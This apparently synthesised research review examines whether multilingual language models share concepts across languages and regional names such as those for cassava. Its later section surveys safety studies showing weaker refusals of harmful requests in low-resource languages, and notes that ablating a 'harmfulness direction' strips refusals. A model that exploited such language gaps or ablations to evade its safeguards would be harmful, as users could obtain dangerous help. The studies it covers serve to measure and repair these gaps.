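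Wong and colleagues used a prompt that asked for a translation without naming the target language. They scored each method by multiplying the share of outputs in the right language by the translation score of those outputs. Across three models and 12 languages, their steering method averaged 21.8, the best other steering method averaged 20.5, and naming the language in the prompt averaged 30.8. When the models had to answer questions about an English passage, steering worked better than naming the language (19.4 against 10.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer), because the unsteered models almost always replied in English.

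These results suggest that models store language and meaning at least partly separately. If each language had its own version of every concept, steering with the same few directions for every sentence should not turn a German translation into a fluent Arabic one. But the English source sentence stayed in the prompt, so the model could still use it while writing the translation. Steering may have changed only the language the model translated into, which would make the result weaker evidence about how the model represents each word.

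The separation is also incomplete, because strengthening language features can change which answer a model gives. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (Wang and Koehn, 2026) added three features for the language of the question at the last token of the prompt. On a test of everyday cause and effect, this raised Gemma 3 12B's average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.8%. Accuracy rose 9.5 points in Swahili but only 1.5 in Estonian. Each question had two options, so the unsteered model was barely better than guessing. Steering may have helped it more with choosing between the answer labels than with understanding the questions.

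### When the model settles language and content

In Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, the switch to English came just before the content in all three models. The table lists the layer at which each effect began.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

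Qian and Scherrer also found the step from language to content in multiple-choice reading questions that a model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the hidden state from the correct run into the wrong one gave Gemma an accuracy of 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Hidden states from other questions never raised accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing. Since the task and scoring were quite different from those used for translation, this is good evidence that content becomes available at the last token at around layer 17.

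They then tried to reproduce the switch to English with sparse features. Intervening with whole hidden states made 76–97% of Gemma's outputs English, but with the selected features the figure was only 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. Wong and colleagues did change the output language with very few features, but they steered towards 12 languages other than English, and English was the exception in their tests. Both studies therefore suggest that a model's tendency towards English is spread across many features.

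By contrast, patching rarely switched the output between closely related languages. For Swedish and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and for Ukrainian and Russian, 50 features at layers 24 and 25 captured over 90% of the direction separating the two languages. Yet even copying the whole hidden state switched only 6–7% of outputs, compared with up to 3% without a patch. The output language may depend on other tokens, which the experiment did not change. A study of *macaxeira* that patched only the end of the prompt could fail for the same reason.

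### Low-resource languages in vision-language encoders

Language information that can be read from a model's representations can also look like the cause of a failure when it isn't. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, studied models that place pictures and captions in one space so that matching pairs lie close together. Given 1,000 pictures, MetaCLIP 2 ranked the right caption first an average of 78.1% of the time in six high-resource languages, but 44.1% in five low-resource ones. In Swahili, it did so 22.1% of the time.

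A classifier could identify a caption's language from its final representation with 99.8% accuracy. When Han and colleagues removed the directions that carried this language signal, the classifier's accuracy fell to about chance, but average performance in the low-resource languages only fell from 44.1% to 43.0%. Removing the same number of random directions had a similar effect. A second model, SigLIP 2, gave the same result. The language signal was therefore not crowding out the meaning, at least in any way that removing directions can correct.

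The researchers then replaced the hidden state at the end of each Swahili caption with the one from its English translation and let the last three layers run as usual. Performance rose from 22.1% to 69.1%, close to the English score of 69.4%. Hidden states from unrelated English captions made performance much worse, so the improvement depended on the content. Hidden states from French translations worked better than those from English ones (78.7%), which counts against the idea that the later layers need English.

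This patch is made so late in the model that it supplies most of the caption's finished meaning. It shows that the last layers can use a good representation and that the Swahili text did not produce one, but it doesn't show where the earlier processing goes wrong. Han and colleagues also retrained the first four layers on translated captions, which raised the Swahili score to 42.1% without an English caption at test time. This agrees with evidence from EuroLLM that much of the difficulty is in getting from the word to the concept.

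Languages that were rarer in web data tended to be further from English after the first few layers (a correlation of −0.88 in MetaCLIP 2 and −0.64 in SigLIP 2). This fits the graded view, but the sample included only ten languages. These models match captions to pictures and don't write text, so chat models may behave differently.

### Why rare names are a blind spot

A model may have a concept for *macaxeira* even if a researcher finds no feature for it, because the sparse autoencoder may have failed to learn one. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains why this happens. In standard training, the size of the average update to a feature is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error, the average update to a feature active in one token in a million is a thousand times smaller than the update to one active in one token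 in a thousand.

The limited amount of training text adds to the problem. Each autoencoder in *Multilingual Steering by Design* learned from about 123 million tokens, or roughly 6 million per language in the multilingual version. There, a name that makes up one in a million of its language's tokens would appear about six times. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar failure with pictures of birds, where the autoencoder learned no feature for purple underparts because they were so rare.

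Autoencoders trained only on English should do even worse, since most regional names may never appear in their training data. *Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that these autoencoders represent infrequent features of other languages weakly or not at all. This is plausible, but the paper's main results are not strong evidence for it. In the table above, features trained on English alone did nearly as well as those trained on 21 languages. Steering towards a whole language relies on features that are active in almost every sentence, so it is a poor test of rare ones.

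Reconstruction quality also varies between models. On Qian and Scherrer's measure, where 1 is perfect, it was 0.90–0.96 for Gemma but 0.26–0.55 for Llama, so they could not run the English test on Llama. Even a good reconstruction gives only one of many possible sets of features, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating that set as the only one.

Researchers could check whether the autoencoder is at fault by replacing the hidden state at a name with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the model still answers questions about "cassava" correctly but starts getting questions about "macaxeira" wrong, the autoencoder has lost information the model was using. Patching the original hidden states avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the autoencoder's features.

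### Concepts that are not single directions

Researchers who use probes, steering or sparse features usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. A concept might instead occupy a curved region, and two names within that region could point in noticeably different directions. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption and grouped hidden states into clusters of any shape.

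To see whether languages share these clusters, they ran 5,000 English sentences and their Mandarin translations through five models. For each sentence they calculated what share of its cluster membership belonged to each cluster, and then compared the two languages:

overlap = sum over clusters of the smaller of the English share and the Mandarin share

They also paired the sentences at random, because two unrelated sentences can overlap through punctuation and grammar.

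| Model | Translations | Random pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, showed almost no sharing beyond chance. The other models showed more, so sharing seems to depend on training. Among the Qwen models, sharing beyond chance did not increase with model size, whereas the feature overlap Anthropic measured in its Claude models did.

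The small differences don't show that concepts are mostly separate. Many clusters reflected grammar more than meaning, and typically more than half the tokens belonged to no cluster. The method drops the assumption about directions, but it still misses rare words. It required at least 50 tokens to form a cluster, so a rare name could never have had one of its own.

### A proposed test for regional names

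Researchers could extend the patching test already suggested for cassava's names to compare all three views. No one has reported such a study. It would need an open model with public training data in many languages, so that researchers can count how often each name appears.

Researchers would collect as many names for cassava as possible, such as *manioc*, *yuca*, *aipim*, *macaxeira*, *singkong* and *muhogo*, along with names for taro and yam in the same languages, such as Indonesian *talas* for taro. They would match each cassava name with another plant's name of similar frequency and the same number of tokens. Native speakers should check the sentences used to count how often each name appears, because some names have other meanings.

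The first part compares similarities. Researchers would put every name into short matched sentences that don't identify the plant, take the hidden state at the name's last token, and calculate for each layer

margin = average similarity to other names for cassava − average similarity to names for taro and yam

Comparing "singkong" with both "cassava" and *talas* would show whether the plant or the language matters more.

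In the second part, researchers would exchange hidden states inside a factual question. Raw cassava can release cyanide, while the best-known irritant in raw taro is calcium oxalate. They would ask what makes raw taro harmful, replace the hidden states at "taro" with those from another name, and see how far the answer shifts towards cyanide:

transfer = (probability of "cyanide" with the rare name − probability before the patch) / (probability with "cassava" − probability before the patch)

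Suppose the probability is 0.05 before the patch, 0.65 after patching in "cassava" and 0.35 after patching in "macaxeira". The "macaxeira" patch raises the probability by 0.30 and the "cassava" patch raises it by 0.60, so the transfer is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. Researchers should patch one name at a time, try every layer, and test patching all of a name's tokens as well as only the last one. Hidden states from unrelated Portuguese words would serve as a control.

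The third part teaches the model something new. Researchers would train it on varied Indonesian sentences stating that an invented dye turns singkong blue and *talas* green, then ask in English what colour the dye turns cassava. They would also ask the English question with the word "singkong" in it, to separate the effect of changing the name from that of changing the language. With four possible colours, guessing gives 25%, and the result could be expressed as

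carry-over = (accuracy under the other name − 25%) / (accuracy under the taught name − 25%)

The model should answer immediately. If it can reason first, it could recall that singkong is cassava and work out the answer from that, which would show that it knows the link but wouldn't show that the two names share a concept. Running the test with and without reasoning would measure how much reasoning helps. Researchers should also repeat the test with the fact taught under the other name, because the model might transfer facts more easily from common names to rare ones than the reverse.

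| Test | Shared view | Separate view | Graded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Clear positive margin for every name | Names cluster by language, so "singkong" is closer to *talas* than to "cassava" | Margin shrinks as names get rarer |
| Exchanged hidden states | Transfer near 1 for every name | Transfer near 0 between languages | Transfer falls as names get rarer |
| New fact | Carries over to every name | Carries over only within a language | Carries over well between common names and poorly to or from rare ones |

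*Aipim* and *macaxeira* would be an especially useful pair, because both are Portuguese names for sweet cassava, used in different parts of Brazil. The separate view, which allows one concept per language, predicts that the two words share their whole representation. The graded view predicts that they share less of it if either word is rare enough. *Mandioca* would be a worse choice, because in the north it means the bitter kind, so a separate representation might be correct.

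The three parts could also give different results. If "macaxeira" passed the first two and failed the third, the model would recognise the plant but store new facts with the name. If it failed the first and passed the second, the two names might lie in different parts of a curved region that later layers process in the same way. Outside researchers could not run the first two parts on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't give them access to hidden states. They could run the third on any model whose developer lets customers train it further.

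## Whether safety behaviour stays the same across languages and names

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm and to add warnings to ordinary advice that could hurt the user. Neither behaviour should change just because a user writes in another language or calls something by another name. Researchers have studied refusals far more than warnings, mostly by translating English requests.

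### Fewer refusals in low-resource languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by share of Common Crawl: ten above 1%, seven between 0.1% and 1%, and six below 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). Each model received 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones in every language, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it had refused. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models refused.

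| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they mostly answered both harmful and harmless requests. In Yoruba, however, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

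People checked 600 of the judge's decisions in the low-resource languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, only the judge had counted the response as a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower. All three models are small and date from 2024, and the gap may be narrower in the leading models.

### Harmfulness as a direction

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. The two failures look the same from outside. To tell them apart, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction:

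1. They ran harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages through a model and recorded the hidden state at the last token, at one layer.
2. They averaged the hidden states for the harmful requests, and separately for the harmless ones.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first and scaled the result to a length of 1.

*v* = (harmful average − harmless average) / |harmful average − harmless average|

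The harmfulness score of a new request is *h* · *v*, where *h* is the request's hidden state. When the researchers removed the direction *v* at a suitable layer, the models refused far fewer harmful requests in high-resource languages, so the models use the information in this direction.

Next they used the same direction to score requests in the other languages. They measured the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 if the score were useless. This chance was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused.

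The scores were lower overall, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model tends to refuse once the score passes 6 (real models have no such sharp cut-off). In English, harmful requests score about 9 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, they score about 5 and 1. The score still separates the two kinds of request in Khmer, but few harmful ones score high enough to trigger a refusal. Consistent with this, adding the direction to the hidden states restored many refusals in low-resource languages, and more of it had to be added than in high-resource ones.

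The harmful and harmless requests came from different English collections, so the direction may partly reflect differences in subject or style, which translation would carry into every language. It can't reflect only those differences, since changing the direction changes whether a model refuses.

### A repair with 32 examples of each kind

If the information is present but the scores have shifted, a small adjustment might be enough. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Without changing the model's parameters, their method pushes the hidden state towards refusal when the classifier labels a request harmful, and away from refusal when it labels a request harmless, to avoid needless refusals.

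They compared this with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which received the same examples. The measure was selectivity:

selectivity = % of harmful requests refused − % of harmless requests refused

| Method | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| New method | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
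| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

The most useful comparison is with the unmodified models in the first row. A gain of 20 points over them is impressive, especially as scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Beating CAST and AdaSteer is less impressive, because CAST did no better than the unmodified models and AdaSteer did much worse.

The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. Its selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 with a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, but rose to 41.5 when the training data also included target-language examples. Qwen and Gemma improved even without them.

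The paper's title draws a sharper contrast than its results support. Gemma still answered some harmful requests after the repair. The classifier had judged 94% of these to be harmless, so the signal may really have been too weak in those cases. Qwen's results fit the title better, because in 68% of its remaining failures the classifier had detected the harm but the push towards refusal had not worked.

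### Whether models represent harm poorly in these languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had offered a different explanation in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that the directions linked to refusal were nearly parallel across languages, but that harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English. On their account, a model often fails to refuse because it hasn't clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

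They measured the clusters with the silhouette score. For each request, *a* is its average distance to requests of the same kind and *b* is its average distance to requests of the other kind:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

The average over all requests is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that overlap.

| Model | English | German | Yoruba |
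|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in every model, as the explanation predicts. But Yoruba scores higher than German in two of the three models, and Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful requests that cluster together but are not well separated from harmless ones. That may be right, but it means the score does not reliably predict how often a model refuses.

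*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) provides stronger support. It added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5 |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9 |

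Here weak clusters and missing refusals correlate almost perfectly. Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba, which is compatible with a low cluster score. The silhouette score uses every dimension of the hidden state, and most of those have nothing to do with harm, so the score can be low even when one direction separates the requests well.

Suppose hidden states have 1,000 dimensions, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones by an average of 6 along a single dimension. A threshold halfway between the two groups on that dimension would sort 99.9% of requests correctly. But the typical distance between two requests is √2000, or 44.7, if they are the same kind and √2036, or 45.1, if they are different kinds. The silhouette score is therefore only about 0.01, which looks like total overlap.

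Ivanova measured the clusters at layer 30, which suits English, but Bashkir's refusal direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25. She may therefore have missed some of the separation at other layers.

The studies also tested different languages. Yoruba is the only low-resource language that appears in all three, and Bashkir and Tajik have even fewer resources by the classification Ivanova uses. When she added the English direction, the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, compared with 24% to 1% in Belarusian. The direction therefore has a weaker effect in Bashkir and Tajik. She did not test how well a single direction separates harmful from harmless requests in those two languages, so the model may represent harm poorly in them even if it does so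 adequately in Swahili or Khmer.

This evidence best fits the graded view of concepts. A direction found from English, French and Chinese text helps identify harmful requests in Sinhala, which it should not do if each language had its own concept of harm. However, the scores tend to be lower in languages with less text.

### What translated requests leave out

All three studies used Google Translate to turn English requests into other languages. A machine translator usually picks a standard word, so these tests probably contain few local names for plants, medicines and poisons. Ivanova checked the new translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones.

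A model has to understand what a request is about before it can recognise that the request is dangerous, and local names could cause a failure at that earlier step. If the model doesn't know a word, adjusting its harmfulness score won't teach it what the word means.

Cassava raises a further problem. Someone who asks how to cook it means no harm, so the request should get a low harmfulness score and the model should not refuse it. The model needs to recall that cassava can contain cyanide and mention this without being asked. A model could refuse every harmful request in every language and still omit this warning.

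### Safety tests by native speakers

The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that translation can also change what is harmful about a request. Several recent tests therefore rely on people from the regions they cover. Native speakers wrote or checked every item in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which covers seven Southeast Asian languages and pairs each item with an English version. For *IndoSafety* (2025), researchers first machine-translated two English collections into Indonesian and checked a sample. One collection read badly in translation, and the other mentioned people and institutions that meant little in Indonesia. A native speaker then edited the text and replaced foreign terms with local ones.

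Aziz and colleagues tried their repair on *IndoSafety*, which also covers colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The models refused 6–16% of harmful requests before the repair and 60–89% after it. The classifier missed about 5% of harmful requests overall, and 2–3% of those about regional sensitivities. But Qwen and Llama still answered 39% and 50% of the region-specific requests it flagged, compared with 28% and 38% of harmful requests in general.

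This is the best sign so far that the harmfulness direction works on text that local people wrote or edited. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because *IndoSafety* had no matching harmless requests and the researchers used translated ones from their own collection. Telling local writing from translated writing would therefore have helped the classifier score well.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on material that native speakers from ten countries had checked. Models that resisted misuse well did not always notice local sensitivities in everyday requests. Some of the 27 models developed for particular countries seemed safe only because their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore mean that a model didn't understand the question, which is a particular risk in tests that use local words.

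The closest examples to the cassava problem are in *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). Experts in six Asian countries and territories wrote questions that are risky only when combined with a picture. One picture showed the poisonous fruit of *Cerbera odollam*, a tree that grows in India. Of three leading models, one gave a correct warning, one refused on general grounds, and one mistook the fruit for unripe mango and explained how to prepare it for a curry. When asked in Tamil whether the user could eat some camphor, all three mistook it for sugar. These are false merges, although the models confused pictures rather than names. Parrish and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate types of failure, so the cases don't show how often such mistakes happen.

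Models can misunderstand regional words even within a widely spoken language. *RegioZH* (2026) tests how well models understand regional varieties of Chinese. Misunderstood terms were the largest group of errors for every model and made up 67% of SeaLLMs' errors. For example, the Taiwanese expression 假仙 literally means "fake immortal" but describes someone who is putting on an act. The 67% figure depends on how many of the questions involve regional terms. Qwen and GLM made fewer mistakes than SeaLLMs, and a larger share of their mistakes involved local customs and institutions.

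### Health advice in different languages

*HealMed* (2026) is a medical test in nine languages, and two medical experts reviewed every translation. On questions with fixed answers, the average accuracy of 14 models was 5.9 percentage points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The five best models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, lost only 1.9 to 5.5 points on average in the three lower-resource languages.

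Ten of the models also wrote free-text answers, which another model graded. The grader flagged problems with medical terms in 50.0% of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones, and gave low safety scores to 16.6% and 22.5% respectively. Most of these models were open ones that did badly in both languages. GPT-5.4 scored as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others. The language gap in medical knowledge has therefore nearly closed for standard Swahili in the best models. The same may not be true of local names, because a model can write good Swahili without having learned what people in one district call a plant.

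Sometimes a model's answers should differ between languages. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, asked 348 professionals whether models should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adapting, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Some variation is legitimate. For example, countries have different screening guidelines, and diet advice that suited Indian women has lost marks on a test based on Western norms. But a drug works the same way everywhere. Bui and colleagues found no test of models' medical answers that separates facts that should stay constant from advice that may vary.

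Cassava root can release cyanide whatever people call it, so a model should give the same warning under every name. Its instructions should depend on which kind of root the user has and how people nearby can process it.

### Cassava under the wrong name

FSANZ, the food standards agency for Australia and New Zealand, treats cassava's many names as a hazard. Its statement *Ready-to-eat cassava chips and hydrocyanic acid* (2016) lists "Cassava names" as one of three key risk factors, along with the variety of cassava and the processing. Most of the cassava chips that companies recalled in Australia because of cyanide between 2008 and October 2014 carried another name for the plant, such as tapioca. In tests of imported chips between 2009 and 2013, 46 of 134 samples failed. FSANZ found no reports of outbreaks in Australia, but cyanide poisoning can cause headache, confusion, convulsions and,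 in severe cases, death.

The fresh root contains compounds called cyanogenic glycosides, which release hydrogen cyanide when they break down. FSANZ calls a root sweet if it can release less than 50 milligrams of hydrogen cyanide per kilogram and bitter if it can release more. Australia permits only the sweet kind. The right preparation depends on how much of these compounds each method removes.

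| Method | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Boiling, steaming, baking or frying | 10–75% |
| Soaking for 3 days, then drying for 3 days | About 86% |
| Soaking for 6 days, then grating and fermenting for 4 days | 98% |
| Crushing and sun-drying into flour | 96–99% |

The first three rows come from FSANZ's *Cassava and bamboo shoots* and the last from *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*. Crushing works well because it breaks open the plant's cells and lets an enzyme reach the main glycoside.

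A false split would probably cause harm by omission. A model that took *muhogo* for an ordinary root vegetable might just tell the user to peel it, cut it up and boil it until soft. A reviewer who didn't know the word would see nothing wrong with the answer, but the user might try eating the root raw, or fry it briefly, because the answer didn't warn against it.

A model that wrongly treats two kinds of cassava as one can give advice that is correct for one and harmful for the other. Suppose a sweet root can release 40 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram and a bitter one 400. If boiling removes 75%, the top of the range, the sweet root is left with 10 and the bitter one with 100 (ignoring changes in water content). Australia's limit for ready-to-eat cassava chips is 10. Someone in northern Brazil who asks how to cook *mandioca* (bitter) and gets instructions for *macaxeira* (sweet) could end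 up with the root at 100. Soaking, grating and fermenting would bring the bitter root down to about 8.

People have probably made this mistake without using a model. A passage reproduced on ECHOcommunity, a website on small-scale farming, describes areas where cooks relied on sun-drying, which removes little cyanide when the roots are not crushed first. Sun-drying was good enough while farmers grew sweet varieties, but when more productive toxic varieties replaced them, it "may suddenly have become insufficient". This probably happened in many parts of East Africa.

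A model that is unsure which root the user has could apply the rule from record matching that weighs the harm of each kind of error. If poisoning is 99 times worse than needless processing, the model should give the instructions for bitter roots whenever the probability that the root is bitter exceeds 1%. That favours caution nearly everywhere, but caution has drawbacks. Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson (2022) point out in *Improving Safety of Cassava Products* that processing bitter roots takes a lot of time, that women often do the work, and that people often prefer bitter varieties. A warning that treats those roots as unfit to eat would therefore be useless to many of the people who need advice most. A shopper in São Paulo who is told to spend ten days preparing the root for dinner will ignore the answer. The model would often do better to ask whether people nearby boil the root or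 make it into flour.

### Remedies and their limits

#### Consistency tests from crosswalks

Developers could take names that a crosswalk lists as exact matches, put each one into the same question, and check whether the model gives the same warning. This test is easy to run on any model, including commercial ones, but it needs three controls. Models sometimes change their answers after a trivial rewording, so the test should include rewordings that keep the name. It should also include names of other plants, because a model that warned about cyanide in every root vegetable would also give the same warning for every matched name. The third control is pairs such as *macaxeira* and northern *mandioca*, for which the cooking instructions should differ.

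The test can only be as good as its list of names. In *CrypticBio*, 15% of species have no recorded English name, and databases are most likely to lack the names that models know least. Lists can also wrongly merge names for different things. *Agri-R1* (2026) trains a model to identify crops and their diseases using a table of accepted names in which "nightshade" counts as tomato, although the word also covers several poisonous plants. Even FSANZ's risk statement lists *mandioca* and *aipim* as names for cassava without saying that *mandioca* can mean the bitter kind. A model could pass a test built from that list by giving the same boiling time for both names.

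#### Looking a name up first

A model with access to a plant database could search for *muhogo*, find *Manihot esculenta*, and then look up how to prepare it. This would help even if the model had a separate concept for each name, since models are much better at using a fact in their context than at recalling one they learned in another language. But the model has to run the search, and nothing prompts it to when it has confidently mistaken one plant for another. Some names will also return more than one plant, or one plant with two kinds of root, and choosing between them requires information about where the user lives.

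Many farmers speak to advice services instead of typing, so a name may be transcribed wrongly before it reaches the database. If it is, even a perfect lookup returns the wrong thing. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) examines one such service's errors in three languages and finds that the largest group in each is the names of crops, fertilisers and other chemicals. In Hindi, the system turned *khād* (fertiliser) into *khādya* (food) 194 times, and *mūng* (green gram) into the word for "mouth" 74 times.

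#### Training text aligned across languages

Several groups have trained models to behave more consistently across languages. Aziz and colleagues list methods that reward safe answers in every language or push matching requests towards similar hidden states. Text translated among many languages may also strengthen the links between them, as it perhaps did late in EuroLLM's training. But translators tend to use standard vocabulary, so a million translated recipes could tie Portuguese more closely to Indonesian without ever mentioning a regional name like *macaxeira*.

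Text that directly links the names, such as dictionary entries, agricultural leaflets that list several local names, and labels that show the common name beside the local one, should help more with rare names. Developers would need to check this text with people who use the words, because a wrong link would teach the model to treat two different things as the same. The text would also need to explain the differences between sweet and bitter roots, or better links could spread the wrong cooking advice further.

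#### Calibration for each language

The repair by Aziz and colleagues needs only 64 examples per language. Gemma's classifier did almost as well when the examples came from a different low-resource language (0.908 against 0.912, where 1 is perfect), but Llama's did much worse (0.628 against 0.804). As with patching, outsiders can't use the method on closed commercial models.

Calibration also corrects the wrong thing for cassava, because it changes when a model refuses, and the cook who asks about *mandioca* needs an answer. One threshold per language can't correct for differences between words in that language. Models handle Portuguese well overall, so a test of Portuguese requests would show little need for adjustment, even if the model had never connected *macaxeira* with cassava.
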